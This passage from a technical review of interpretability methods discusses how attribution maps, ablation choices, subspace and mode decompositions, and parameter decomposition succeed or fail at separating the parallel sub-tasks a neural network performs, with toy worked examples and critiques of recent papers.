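| π0.5, text to actions | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5, between image and text | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5, between image and text, and text to actions | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| OpenVLA, nothing blocked | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
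| OpenVLA, image to actions | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| OpenVLA, text to actions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The results for text don't establish that π0.5 hardly needs its instruction or that OpenVLA depends on it completely, because blocking a route isn't the same as removing an input. In π0.5, the instruction can still reach the actions through the image tokens, which have already exchanged information with the text. This would explain why success on the Goal tasks stays at 96.5% when only the direct route from text is blocked, but falls to 11.5% without the earlier exchange. In OpenVLA, the text comes after the image, so the text tokens can also carry visual information, and blocking them may remove much more than the instruction.

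On LIBERO-10, blocking the exchange between image and text reduced π0.5's success to zero, but also blocking the route from text to actions raised it to 71.5%. The policy can succeed without the exchange, so the exchange isn't strictly necessary, despite the drop to zero. The first block probably left the text half-processed, and this text disrupted the actions until the second block kept it from reaching them.

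Shi and colleagues also altered the inputs directly. Replacing the target object with background lowered success by an average of 76 percentage points for π0.5 and 48 for OpenVLA. Removing the robot from the image lowered OpenVLA's success even more, by 69 points. Changing the object named in the instruction from "moka pot" to "frypan" reduced success from 75% to 30%, but other substitutions made little difference. The policy often carried on with the original task, which suggests that the scene alone sometimes determined what the robot did.

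### Following an instruction with several stages

In navigation, the relevant part of an instruction changes as the robot moves. If a robot is told to walk past a pool table and stop in front of a television, then when it stops, the television may be visible only in a recent image, while older images show the pool table. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) found that heat maps from an existing method barely changed between stages like these, with an average similarity of 96.8%. The paper's own method reduced this to 57.4%.

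The method multiplies the attention between each instruction word and image patch by the gradient of the chosen action's logit, and keeps the positive values. For each image, it then averages the positions of the credited words in the instruction, where 0 is the first word and 1 is the last. Past images get more weight if their average position is close to the current image's. If the current position is 0.8, for example, past images at 0.75 and 0.2 get weights of about 0.90 and 0.10. The method uses the weighted past images to adjust how much each word contributes to the current image's map, then filters out isolated patches.

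Noise would do well on that measure, as it would on the randomisation tests. To test faithfulness, Yao and colleagues masked the highlighted regions and measured how much the log-probability of the chosen action fell, beyond the average fall for random masks. On the R2R navigation benchmark, the fall was 0.320 for their method and 0.177 for Grad-CAM. On another benchmark, RxR, the falls were 0.285 and 0.278, so the advantage almost disappeared. Most of the gain on R2R came from the basic combination of attention and gradients, which reached 0.266 by itself. Adding only the adjustment for stages raised this to 0.278.

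These tests measure the next action, not whether the robot reaches its destination. Yao and colleagues also used the maps to interpret navigation errors. In one case, the robot should have passed a stove on its way into a dining room but turned towards the stove instead. The attribution was stronger for "stove" than for "passing by", so they concluded that the policy had neglected the action phrase. One could test this by rewording that phrase, running the robot again from the same position, and checking whether it still turns towards the stove.

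## Why is it hard to tell apart tasks that one network does in parallel?

A driving network may locate the lane, detect pedestrians and read signs from the same camera image. Some of these sub-tasks have their own outputs, such as the position of the lane, and we can attribute each output separately, as with the policy and value maps of the Atari agents. The sub-tasks are still hard to tell apart inside the network, because the same hidden units can affect several outputs.

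Other sub-tasks are combined into a single output number. Suppose a robot's speed command is the sum of two computations, one for following its owner and one for avoiding people, and the owner is standing in front of it. The owner's pixels raise the speed by 2 through the first computation and lower it by 2 through the second. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values add the two contributions together, so they give these pixels an attribution of 0, the same as a blank wall. Hiding the owner doesn't change the speed either. Contributions of 5 and −5 would produce the same map, and so would a network that ignored people. To tell these networks apart, we have to look at their hidden units, which the two computations may share.

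### Two separate tasks in two shared units

Rao and colleagues kept the outputs of their DiFull test apart by disconnecting them, but most networks pass everything through common layers. A network of four lines shows what can happen there:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = x₁ − x₂

A = (h₁ + h₂)/2 = x₁

B = (h₁ − h₂)/2 = x₂

The network has inputs x₁ and x₂, hidden units h₁ and h₂, and outputs A and B, one for each task. At the input (3, 1), the hidden units are 4 and 2, and the outputs are 3 and 1. The gradient with respect to the inputs is (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. With a baseline of zero, every method that is exact for linear models attributes all of A to x₁ and all of B to x₂, so the input attributions for the two tasks don't overlap.

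Suppose we ablate h₁, which means disabling it to see what it contributes. Setting it to zero lowers A from 3 to 1 and B from 1 to −1, a drop of 2 in each. Adding noise with variance s² to h₁ instead raises the variance of each output by s²/4. In both experiments, the two tasks appear to share h₁ equally.

The tasks are still fully separate along other directions in the hidden space. The hidden values (4, 2) equal 3·(1, 1) + 1·(1, −1), where the 3 comes only from x₁ and the 1 only from x₂. Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), which gives A = 0 and B = 1, so this removes task A and leaves task B unchanged. Similarly, noise along (1, 1) changes only A. Ablating one unit at a time never tests these diagonal directions. Here we know the directions from the formulas, but in a trained network we need a method to find them.

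### Units with several meanings

The unit h₁ responds to two unrelated inputs. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) calls such units polysemantic and gives the example of a unit in a vision network that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Heat maps for this unit could mark a cat in one photograph and a car door in another, and both could be faithful.

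One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties such as "contains a bicycle") than it has dimensions. Suppose a single hidden unit computes h = f₁ − f₂, where f₁ is 1 if the image contains a bicycle and f₂ is 1 if it contains a piano, and each is 0 otherwise. Two ReLUs can recover f₁ as max(0, h) and f₂ as max(0, −h), except when both objects are present, because h is then 0 and neither is detected. If each object appears independently in 1% of images, that happens in one image in 10,000, so using one unit instead of two causes few errors.

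In this network, ablating h disables both detectors, and no other direction could separate them because h is the only dimension. How well later layers can recover the features also depends on how they read them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that when two rare features share one dimension, a ReLU recovers nearly all the variance of each, while the best linear readout recovers only half. They also report that a linear readout needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features active at once, while more elaborate decoders need a width roughly proportional to that number. A network that does many sub-tasks on one image is likely to have many features active together, which makes them harder to recover.

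*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) notes that polysemantic units become more common in the later layers of the image classifier InceptionV1. Features in later layers are more specific and therefore rarer, as a floppy ear is rarer than an edge, so they can share dimensions with fewer collisions. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because polysemantic units have another possible cause. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) points out that a network may have as many dimensions as features but store the features in directions that don't line up with its units. The four-line network does this with two features, two dimensions and no superposition, and both its hidden units are polysemantic.

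*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) treats neurons that respond to several distinct features as evidence of superposition in a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. That evidence is too weak, because h₁ would pass the same test. The difference between rotation and superposition matters in practice because the right directions separate features completely if they are only rotated, but leave some interference if they are in superposition.

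### The replacement value changes the answer

Ablating a unit means replacing its value, and researchers disagree about which value to use instead. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. It can delete information the network needed, or it can insert false information, which they call spoofing. Suppose a classifier relies on one unit to distinguish two equally common images. Without the unit's information, it should give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If we insert the unit's value from the other image, the classifier becomes certain of the wrong answer and the loss is infinite, which overstates how much the missing information mattered.

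The choice can also change which sub-task a unit seems to serve. For example, a vision-language model might have a unit that is 1 when the instruction asks for a caption and 0 when it asks a question. Later layers write a caption if the unit is close to 1 and answer a question if it is close to 0. The two kinds of instruction are equally common.

| Ablation | Value during captioning | Value during question answering | Task that seems to need the unit |
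|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | Captioning |
| Mean over each task's own inputs | 1 | 0 | Neither |
| Mean over both tasks | 0.5 | 0.5 | Possibly both |
| Resampled from a random input of either task | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 | Both |
| Weak noise | Near 1 | Near 0 | Neither |
| Counterfactual: same image, other instruction | 0 | 1 | Both |
| Optimal constant, fitted to each task | 1 | 0 | Neither |

All seven results are correct, but they measure different things. Replacing the unit's 1 with 0 makes captioning fail, which shows that captioning depends on that value. Replacing it with the unit's mean over captioning inputs shows that the unit carries no information about which caption to write. Anyone who reports that a unit "belongs to" a task therefore needs to give the replacement value and the inputs used to compute it.

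The last row, optimal ablation, is Li and Janson's own proposal. It replaces a component with the constant that least disturbs the model's output on a sub-task, and finds this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants and its average loss can't be lower than the loss for the best constant. Any extra damage from zero, mean or resampled values must therefore come from spoofing. This guarantee doesn't cover noise and counterfactual ablation, because their replacements can still depend on the current input.

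Li and Janson measured the difference on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage measured by the older methods was therefore spoofing. The ranking of components by optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with the counterfactual ranking, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These rankings cover one language sub-task, so they don't show how often the choice of ablation method would move a component from one sub-task to another, or how large the effect is in vision models.

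A better constant doesn't help if the unit is the wrong thing to ablate. Li and Janson show that the mean is the best constant when the rest of the model is linear and the loss is squared error, as it can be for the four-line network. If x₁ and x₂ are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the best constant for h₁ is 0, and replacing h₁ with it gives both A and B an error variance of ½. Even the best constant therefore makes h₁ look equally important to two unrelated tasks.

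### Backup routes

Ablating a unit can also leave performance on a task unchanged even when the intact network uses that unit for the task. Suppose a main unit m copies the input x, a backup computes b = max(0, x − m), and the output is m + b. At x = 1, the main unit is 1 and the backup is 0, so the main unit supplies the whole output. If we set the main unit to zero, the backup rises to 1 and the output stays the same. The network can therefore produce this output without the main unit, but it would be wrong to conclude that the intact network doesn't use it.

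When a network does several sub-tasks, a backup can make a shared unit look specialised. Suppose two tasks both use a unit m, but only the first has a backup for it. Ablating m then harms only the second task, and we would wrongly conclude that the first never used m.

Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate routes that the intact model did not use. They doubt that a model has many dormant routes for a complex sub-task, because these would waste capacity. But they expect more redundancy in models trained with dropout, which disables random units during training so that the model learns to work without them. Training probably affects how common these backup routes are.

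Ablating a second part can also undo much of the damage from ablating the first, as blocking a second attention route did in the robot policy π0.5. Testing parts one at a time would miss this effect, so the obvious fix is to test combinations.

### Testing every combination of 24 units

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (Nam, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studies a network small enough to test every combination of the units that represent a task. The network handles facts about animals, not images. Given one of 350 animals and one of 36 classes of feature, such as "category", it predicts which features in that class the animal has. Each class counts as a task. A layer of 24 units represents the task, so there are 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible masks per task, each switching off a different combination of units. Computing the results for all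 36 tasks took nearly 100 hours on a graphics processor.

Ordinary ablation measures how well the network does with a given mask. Nam and colleagues instead ask which masks are likely, given that the network did well. They weight each mask by p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy with that mask, so a mask with 95% accuracy counts 19 times as much as one with 50%. If the task depends on a unit, the heavily weighted masks nearly always keep it. If the unit interferes, they nearly always remove it, and if it is irrelevant, they keep it about half the time. A unit's importance is high when its probability of being kept is close to 1 or 0, and zero when that probability is ½.

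Across ten trained copies, a unit's importance had a correlation of 0.661 with its activity, but many highly active units had little importance, so a map of activity would have overstated their importance. The tasks are easy to tell apart from the full pattern of kept units, but almost impossible to tell apart from any one unit. Knowing the whole mask reduced the uncertainty about the task by 82.6%, whereas knowing whether a single unit was kept typically reduced it by only about 4.21%.

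Many weak clues could account for the whole effect without complicated interactions, since twenty-four independent clues worth 4.21% each would add up to about 101%. Nam and colleagues' measure supports this reading, because dependencies between units accounted for only 4.62% of the entropy of the masks. A deeper network could have many more dependencies.

Setting units to zero was also safer here than usual, because the network had learned during training to predict no features when all the task units were zero. Larger networks rarely have a value that means "no task", and each added unit doubles the number of masks. Nam and colleagues trained a second network to sample good masks with about 1% of the computation. Its errors were small but measurable, and they have tested it only on this model.

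### Neurons shared by four vision-language tasks

For large vision-language models, researchers have to select units by a score that takes less computation and ablate them in groups. Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *From Heads to Neurons*, did this with two models of about seven billion parameters, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They collected 12,000 photographs, each annotated for four tasks: answering a question, reading text, writing a caption, and picking the right caption from 50 candidates (retrieval). Every task uses the same photographs and mainly the instruction changes, so differences between tasks don't come from different kinds of picture.

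To find the attention heads that matter to a task, HONES replaces each head's output with the average output of the other heads in its layer and measures how much the model's performance falls. It then scores the neurons in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron's contribution is how much its output points towards the correct answer, and its score is how much this contribution shrinks when HONES disables the important heads. HONES treats the top 1% of neurons as critical to the task.

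Suppressing these neurons reduced performance by an average of 18.4% in LLaVA and 21.9% in Qwen, compared with 1.2% and 2.0% for random neurons. Without the step that disables heads, the falls were 5.3% and 8.2%, so that step accounts for most of the reduction. Wang and colleagues treat a larger fall as a sign of better selection, but spoofing would also make the falls larger, so their size should be interpreted with some caution.

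They then grouped the neurons by the tasks they had been critical for and suppressed one group at a time. The table shows the percentage drop in LLaVA's performance for some of these groups, where negative numbers mean improvement.

| Neurons suppressed | Questions | Reading text | Captions | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions only | 5.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Reading text only | −0.5 | 6.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
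| Captions only | 0.5 | −2.0 | 6.2 | −0.2 |
| Retrieval only | 0.3 | −2.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |
| Questions and reading text | 1.3 | 9.8 | – | – |
| Questions and retrieval | 10.7 | – | – | 6.3 |
| Questions, reading text and captions | 1.4 | 3.1 | 14.3 | – |
| All four tasks | 1.4 | 0.2 | 3.9 | 1.2 |

The tasks are partly separable. Suppressing neurons critical to only one task mainly harmed that task, and reduced performance on the others by at most 1.5%. But for every task, in both models, suppressing some shared group did more damage than suppressing the task's own neurons. In Qwen, for example, suppressing the neurons shared by question answering and retrieval reduced question-answering performance by 26.0%, compared with 14.8% for the neurons specific to question answering. This comparison is biased towards the shared neurons, because it sets the most damaging of seven shared groups against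 a single specific one.

The table gives reasons to doubt Wang and colleagues' conclusion that neurons for question answering act as a hub that supports the other tasks. The group shared by question answering, reading text and captioning ranked in the top 1% for all three, yet suppressing it reduced captioning performance by 14.3% and question answering by only 1.4%. Either question answering has other routes to the same information or the score overstates the importance of these neurons. Suppressing the neurons shared by all four tasks, where one might expect a hub, did little damage to any of them.

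The groups also depend on the photographs. When Wang and colleagues removed the text from the images, the group whose suppression most damaged captioning became the one shared by question answering and captioning but not text reading. When two tasks do depend on shared neurons, they may use a common computation, such as recognising objects, or separate directions that involve the same neurons. Suppressing h₁ in the four-line network would also make h₁ look like a hub.

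## Which methods separate parallel tasks, and how well?

The four-line network's two tasks separate completely along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which we could read from its formulas. In a trained network with thousands of units, a method has to search for such directions or divide the computation in some other way. Existing methods decompose different things, and researchers have tested them on very different networks.

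| What the method takes apart | Networks tested | Were the true sub-tasks known? |
|---|---|---|
| A heat map, using subspaces of one layer | Image classifiers | No, apart from one known fault |
| The contributions of hidden units | Image classifiers, models of the retina | No, only the class labels |
| The filters, into one sub-network per class | Image classifiers | No, only the class labels |
| A layer's activity, into one subspace per task | Small recurrent networks; vision and language models, without ablation | The tasks were known, but not how the network did them |
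| The weights | Toy models, then a small language model | Yes in the toy models, no in the language model |

### Splitting one heat map into several

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) use an orthogonal matrix U = (U₁ | … | U_K) to divide the activation space of one layer of an image classifier into K mutually orthogonal subspaces. If a is the activation vector at one position in that layer, its projections onto the subspaces add up to a, so adding this step to the network doesn't change its output.

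The attribution of subspace k is

R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc),

where c describes how the output responds to each activation. For gradient times input, c is the gradient. For relevance propagation, it is each unit's relevance divided by its activation. The attributions of the K subspaces always add up to the layer's total.

For example, suppose the four-line network had a single output, A + B, which equals h₁. At the input (3, 1), the activations are (4, 2) and the gradient is (1, 0). Attribution by unit gives 4 to h₁ and 0 to h₂. Attribution by direction gives (6/√2) · (1/√2) = 3 to (1, 1) and (2/√2) · (1/√2) = 1 to (1, −1). Both methods' attributions add up to 4, but only attribution by direction separates the tasks' contributions, which are 3 from A and 1 from B.

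A second backward pass propagates each R_k to the pixels and produces one heat map per subspace. Under some assumptions about the network and the attribution method, these maps sum to the ordinary heat map. In the robot example, the pixels showing the owner both raise the robot's speed by 2 and lower it by 2. The ordinary map shows 0 for these pixels, while a good split would show 2 in one map and −2 in another.

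To find the subspaces for a class, the method, called DRSA, maximises

M⁰·⁵ over subspaces of [M² over images of max(0, R_k)].

Mᵖ is a generalised mean, the p-th root of the average of the values raised to the power p. M² favours large values. A subspace with attributions of 4 and 0 on two images gets 2.83, while one with 2 and 2 gets 2, so M² rewards subspaces that matter a great deal on some images. M⁰·⁵ favours balance. Two subspaces with attributions of 4 and 0 get 1, while two with 2 and 2 get 2, which keeps the attribution from concentrating in one subspace.

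The objective sets negative attributions to zero, so a sub-task that only lowers the output contributes nothing to the objective. Collecting the robot's avoidance of people into one subspace therefore does not improve the objective, although a split heat map could reveal this kind of hidden conflict.

For the class "basketball" in VGG16, four subspaces produced separate maps for the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Chormai and colleagues tested such splits by removing patches in the order given by all four maps together and recording how the class score fell. The table shows the area under the score curve (lower is better), with relevance propagation as the attribution method.

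| Subspaces | VGG16, objects | NFNet-F0, objects | ResNet18, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary heat map) | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Random | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
| Fitted to the activations alone | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| DRSA | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

Even random subspaces did better than an ordinary heat map, so part of the gain comes from using four maps at once. Taking the output's response into account improved the result on two networks but not on NFNet-F0, the most accurate of them. Maps also score higher on this test when they highlight different places, so separating two sub-tasks that use the same pixels, as the robot's do, would not raise the score.

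A simpler version of the method keeps only the most relevant direction for each class. On VGG16, the heat map for this direction had an area of 5.36 (lower is better), compared with 5.97 for the whole layer and 7.92 for the most active direction. On NFNet-F0, the single direction was slightly worse than the whole layer, at 3.84 against 3.75. A single direction can therefore carry much of what an ordinary heat map shows about a class, and it need not be the most active one.

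One experiment had a known answer, because earlier research had found that VGG16 uses watermarks in Chinese characters as evidence for the class "carton". One of DRSA's four subspaces picked up the watermark, and its attribution distinguished watermarked images from others with an AUROC of 0.909, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. An earlier method that groups similar heat maps reached 0.842. When Chormai and colleagues added watermarks to a quarter of the images from similar classes, accuracy fell from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high attributions from the carton score recovered 3.6 percentage points. Retraining the last layer recovered 4.8 but required examples with artificial watermarks.

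The subspaces usually correspond to kinds of visual evidence rather than whole tasks. In an example with eight subspaces and six kinds of butterfly, one subspace responded to white dots and mattered for both monarchs and admirals. The user chooses the number of subspaces in advance, so finding four subspaces doesn't show that the network has four strategies.

### Groups of units that act together

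Tanaka and colleagues attributed the responses of their retina model to individual hidden units. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, a method for finding groups of units that repeatedly act together. CODEC first uses Integrated Gradients to attribute the highest logit of ResNet-50 to the units in a hidden layer. It then adds up the attributions over all positions to get one contribution per channel, where a channel is the set of units that share a filter. Repeating this for 50,000 photographs gives a table of contributions.

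A sparse autoencoder then summarises the table. This is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active parts. It approximates each photograph's list of contributions c as

c ≈ D · z,

where each column of D is a "mode", a fixed pattern of contributions across channels, and z records how strongly each mode is present. Most entries of z are zero. If three channels contribute (2, 1, 1) in one photograph and (4, 2, 2) in another, one mode with strengths 1 and 2 describes both. Across the layers, the modes accounted for 85% of the variation in contributions on average.

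Analysing contributions instead of activations removes channels that are active but don't affect the output. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. In early layers, channels with large positive contributions in some parts of an image tended to have large negative ones elsewhere. This link weakened in later layers, where more channels mostly raised or mostly lowered the score.

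The modes matched the 1,000 ImageNet classes better than individual channels or modes learned from activations did, especially in the middle layers. Melander and colleagues point out that the autoencoder never received the class labels. However, the contributions depend on the gradient of the highest logit, which adds information about the predicted class before the autoencoder processes them. This gives contributions an advantage over activations in this comparison.

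Their ablation tests provide stronger evidence. For the class "black widow", they removed the 2% of channels with the largest weights in the two most closely matching modes. Accuracy on black widows fell sharply, while other classes were largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could recognise little except black widows. In tests over many classes, contributions identified such channels more reliably than activations did.

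These tests still remove whole channels. Even if a mode correctly describes how channels work together on one task, removing those channels can harm several tasks, as ablating h₁ did. Modes also aren't necessarily specific to one class. In a middle layer, two modes associated with "violin" responded to features such as shiny wood and hands, which also appeared in photographs of other classes.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ViT-B, a vision transformer, treating its tokens as positions and its internal dimensions as channels. Contributions again guided ablation better than activations did, but ablation worked less well than in convolutional networks. The researchers suggest that summing contributions over tokens may be the wrong way to summarise a transformer.

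They also applied CODEC to convolutional models that predict the responses of 4 to 17 retinal ganglion cells, this time explaining how unusual the cells' combined response was instead of a logit. Different modes drove the cells at different times, and the pattern of light to which a cell was most sensitive changed with the combination of active modes. The modes are promising hypotheses to test on the retina itself because the models' hidden units correlate closely with recordings from real interneurons, the cells that pass signals to ganglion cells.

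Like DRSA, CODEC's mode analysis uses only positive contributions. The full table includes channels that work against an output, but the modes don't describe how these channels act together.

### One sub-network per class

An older approach asks which filters a network needs for each class. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks*, give each filter a mask value m between 0 and 1 and train these values on images of a single class, leaving the weights fixed. If r is the filter's response, the training minimises the classification error plus

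β(mr)² + (r − mr)²

for each filter. The first term discourages keeping the filter, and the second discourages changing its response. After training, filters with m above 0.5 form the sub-network for that class. On their own, the two terms are smallest at m = 1/(1 + β), whatever the response r, so only the classification error can distinguish the useful filters from the rest.

The sub-networks' high accuracy is very weak evidence that they can tell classes apart, because each was tested only on images from its own class. On ImageNet, accuracy for most classes rose from 70–90% in the full network to over 90% in their own sub-networks. On Places365, a set of photographs of scenes, it rose from 40–70% to over 90%. But a network that output "panda" for every image would also reach 100% on pandas. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a sub-network can output its class whatever the image shows.

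They therefore ran a second test, in which they joined photographs of four different classes into one image and measured what share of a sub-network's strongest responses fell on the photograph of its own class. In VGG16, this share began to rise at the eighth layer and was highest in the last two. It peaked before the last layer in ResNet50 and was low throughout DenseNet121, in which many layers connect directly to one another. The filters for a class thus respond selectively to it in some layers, but the test doesn't show how removing those filters would affect other classes.

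The overlap between sub-networks suggests which layers separate the classes. In the first seven layers of VGG16, pairs of sub-networks shared an average of more than about 90% of their filters, and they shared less in later layers. When VGG16 misclassified an ImageNet photograph, the sub-networks for the correct and predicted classes had an average overlap of 78.6%, compared with 73.7% between the correct class and others. Hu and colleagues use this greater overlap to explain the mistakes. But classes that look similar are likely both to share filters and to be confused with each other, so the shared filters may not be the cause.

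### Double dissociation

Neurologists have a stricter test for separate functions, called double dissociation. If damage to one part of the brain impairs face recognition but not reading, reading might just be easier. If damage to another part impairs reading but not face recognition, that explanation fails, and the two functions probably rely on different parts.

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this into a score for two parts of a network and two tasks:

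DDI = max(0, smaller intended drop − larger unintended drop).

An intended drop is the accuracy a task loses when we ablate its own part, and an unintended drop is the accuracy it loses when we ablate the other part. Suppose ablating the first part lowers accuracy by 0.6 on its own task and 0.1 on the other, while ablating the second part lowers accuracy by 0.5 on its own task and 0.2 on the other. The score is then 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. If ablating either part lowers both accuracies by 0.5, the score is 0.

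Saha and colleagues use three methods to divide a layer's activity into two task subspaces and a remainder. The most restrictive assigns whole units to each part. The second allows a rotation, like the change from h₁ and h₂ to the diagonal directions in the four-line network. The third also allows limited stretching and slanting, so the two subspaces need not be at right angles. In each case, they train the division so that a simple linear readout from each subspace can perform the corresponding task. To test the subspaces, they set the activity in one of them to zero at every time step, convert the result back to the original units and let the network continue.

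The recurrent networks tested had 256 units. In one experiment, each network learned 11 tasks, including pointing in the opposite direction to a stimulus and reporting the stronger of two stimuli, which need different computations. In another, the networks received simple numerical inputs representing moving coloured dots and reported either the motion or the colour, depending on a cue. Softplus and tanh are smooth activation functions. Softplus resembles a ReLU, while tanh limits values to between −1 and 1.

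| Tasks and activation function | Units | Rotation | Rotation and stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Opposite direction and stronger stimulus, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

Studying individual units would have revealed no separation in the tanh networks, although their tasks were at least partly separable. The last column also allows every rotation, so the fall from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus networks must come from an imperfect search or chance variation in the test. The scores may therefore understate how far the tasks can be separated.

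The score of 0.28 for motion and colour is also better than it looks, because reducing one task to chance without harming the other would score only about 0.37. That is the drop from the intact networks' accuracy of about 87% to the 50% expected from guessing.

Two controls make it unlikely that the flexible method would separate any pair of tasks it was given. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009 on the motion and colour tasks, and transformations trained on shuffled answers scored 0.010. The method also failed to separate tasks that share a computation. Even with the best settings, it scored at most 0.05 when the two tasks were to report the stronger stimulus with and without a delay, or with and without a second set of stimuli to ignore.

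The same networks show why ablation is necessary. Saha and colleagues found that the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion accounted for 77% of the variation, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network could therefore make its decisions without the motion information along that direction. Only removing subspaces of about 15 dimensions had a large effect.

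This weakens the evidence from Saha and colleagues, who tested vision models without ablation. They trained subspaces for an image's content and its artistic style, using photographs redrawn in the styles of many paintings. They then searched each subspace for the images most similar to a given one. In the vision transformer Swin-Base, images of the same style appeared among the nearest neighbours 16.1 times as often in the style subspace as in the content subspace. Images of the same content appeared 5.3 times as often in the content subspace as in the style subspace. With whole units, both ratios were close to 1, so the two subspaces found either kind of match about equally well.

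These ratios show that content and style can be read from Swin-Base separately, but not that the network uses them separately. The motion direction, for example, was easy to read but made almost no difference. The abstract nevertheless describes content and style as dissociating "under subspace ablation". Removing the content subspace and checking whether the model can still recognise textures would settle the matter, and Saha and colleagues name this as a next step. Style was also hard to find in every kind of subspace in the ResNets. Tests on language models had the same limitation, because sentence structure and meaning could be read from different subspaces but no ablation tested whether the models depended on that division.

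### Taking apart the weights

Subspaces and modes describe a network's activity, but the computation itself is in the weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, write a network's full list of weights as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C.

Training makes the components add up to the original weights, minimizes how many of them the network needs for any one input, and keeps each one simple, involving few layers and few directions within a layer. A component can still span several layers and parts of many units, so it doesn't have to match the network's division into layers and units.

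The first layer of the four-line network shows how needing few components can reveal a task. We can split its weights by input or by hidden unit:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Split by input | adds x₁ to h₁ and h₂ | adds x₂ to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂ |
| Split by hidden unit | computes all of h₁ | computes all of h₂ |

At the input (3, 0), the split by input needs only its first component. The split by hidden unit needs both, because h₁ and h₂ are both 3. So if many inputs contain only one of x₁ and x₂, the method selects the split by input, which matches the two tasks.

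If every input contains both, each split needs two components, so this criterion can't choose between the splits. This is a serious limitation for parallel tasks, because a driving network may search for lanes, pedestrians and signs in every frame, and all three computations may always be necessary. The method can distinguish the splits only when the computations vary, for example because some frames contain no pedestrians.

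Braun and colleagues' attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) estimates how much each component matters for a given input from the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, because ablating every combination of components would take far too many runs. It then keeps the k components with the highest attributions and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves.

The gradient estimate can fail in the same way as a gradient heat map. For example, we can treat the two weights in the dog detector min(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 1) as components, with each weight equal to 1. When the cues are clear, both components get zero attribution, although removing both would lower the score from 1 to 0.

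Braun and colleagues tested APD on three toy models whose mechanisms they knew. One stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread its functions over several layers. APD recovered the mechanisms in all three with small errors.

However, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, report that APD worked only within a narrow range of settings, even on toy models. The user has to choose k, the number of components needed for each input, which is normally unknown. APD also uses a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the whole network. They also criticise its reliance on gradient attributions, partly because some attribution methods fail randomisation tests. Plain gradients passed the best-known of those tests, so the better objection is that a gradient can't predict the effect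 of removing a whole component.

Their own method, SPD, replaces the gradient estimate with random ablations. A small network predicts each component's importance g, from 0 to 1, for the current input. The method then multiplies the component by

m = g + (1 − g) · r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, one with g = 0.6 keeps between 60% and 100%, and one with g = 0 can have any strength. Training requires the randomly weakened network to give the same output as the original, and penalises high values of g. A component can therefore have low importance only if the network tolerates its partial or complete removal, in combination with other removals.

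This catches the mistake in the dog detector. If both components had g = 0, there would be a 50% chance that their random strengths added up to less than 1, and the score would fall short by 1/6 on average. Training would then raise g for at least one of them.

SPD also saves memory because each of its components is a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, each component needs 2,000 numbers instead of a million. SPD recovered the mechanisms in all the toy models used for APD and in two harder ones on which APD failed. However, its components must later be grouped into complete mechanisms. This was easy for Bushnaq and colleagues because they knew the correct groups in their toy models. For ordinary networks, they propose grouping components that tend to be active together, which would again risk merging tasks that run on every input.

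Random ablation can miss rare combinations. Suppose ten components are redundant, and the output fails only if all ten fall below a tenth of their full strength. With independent random strengths, this happens once in ten billion trials, so training would almost certainly never encounter it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for the most damaging ablations and trains the components to withstand them. This adversarial version, VPD, is stricter than random ablation because removing the components labelled unimportant, in any combination, should leave the output nearly unchanged.

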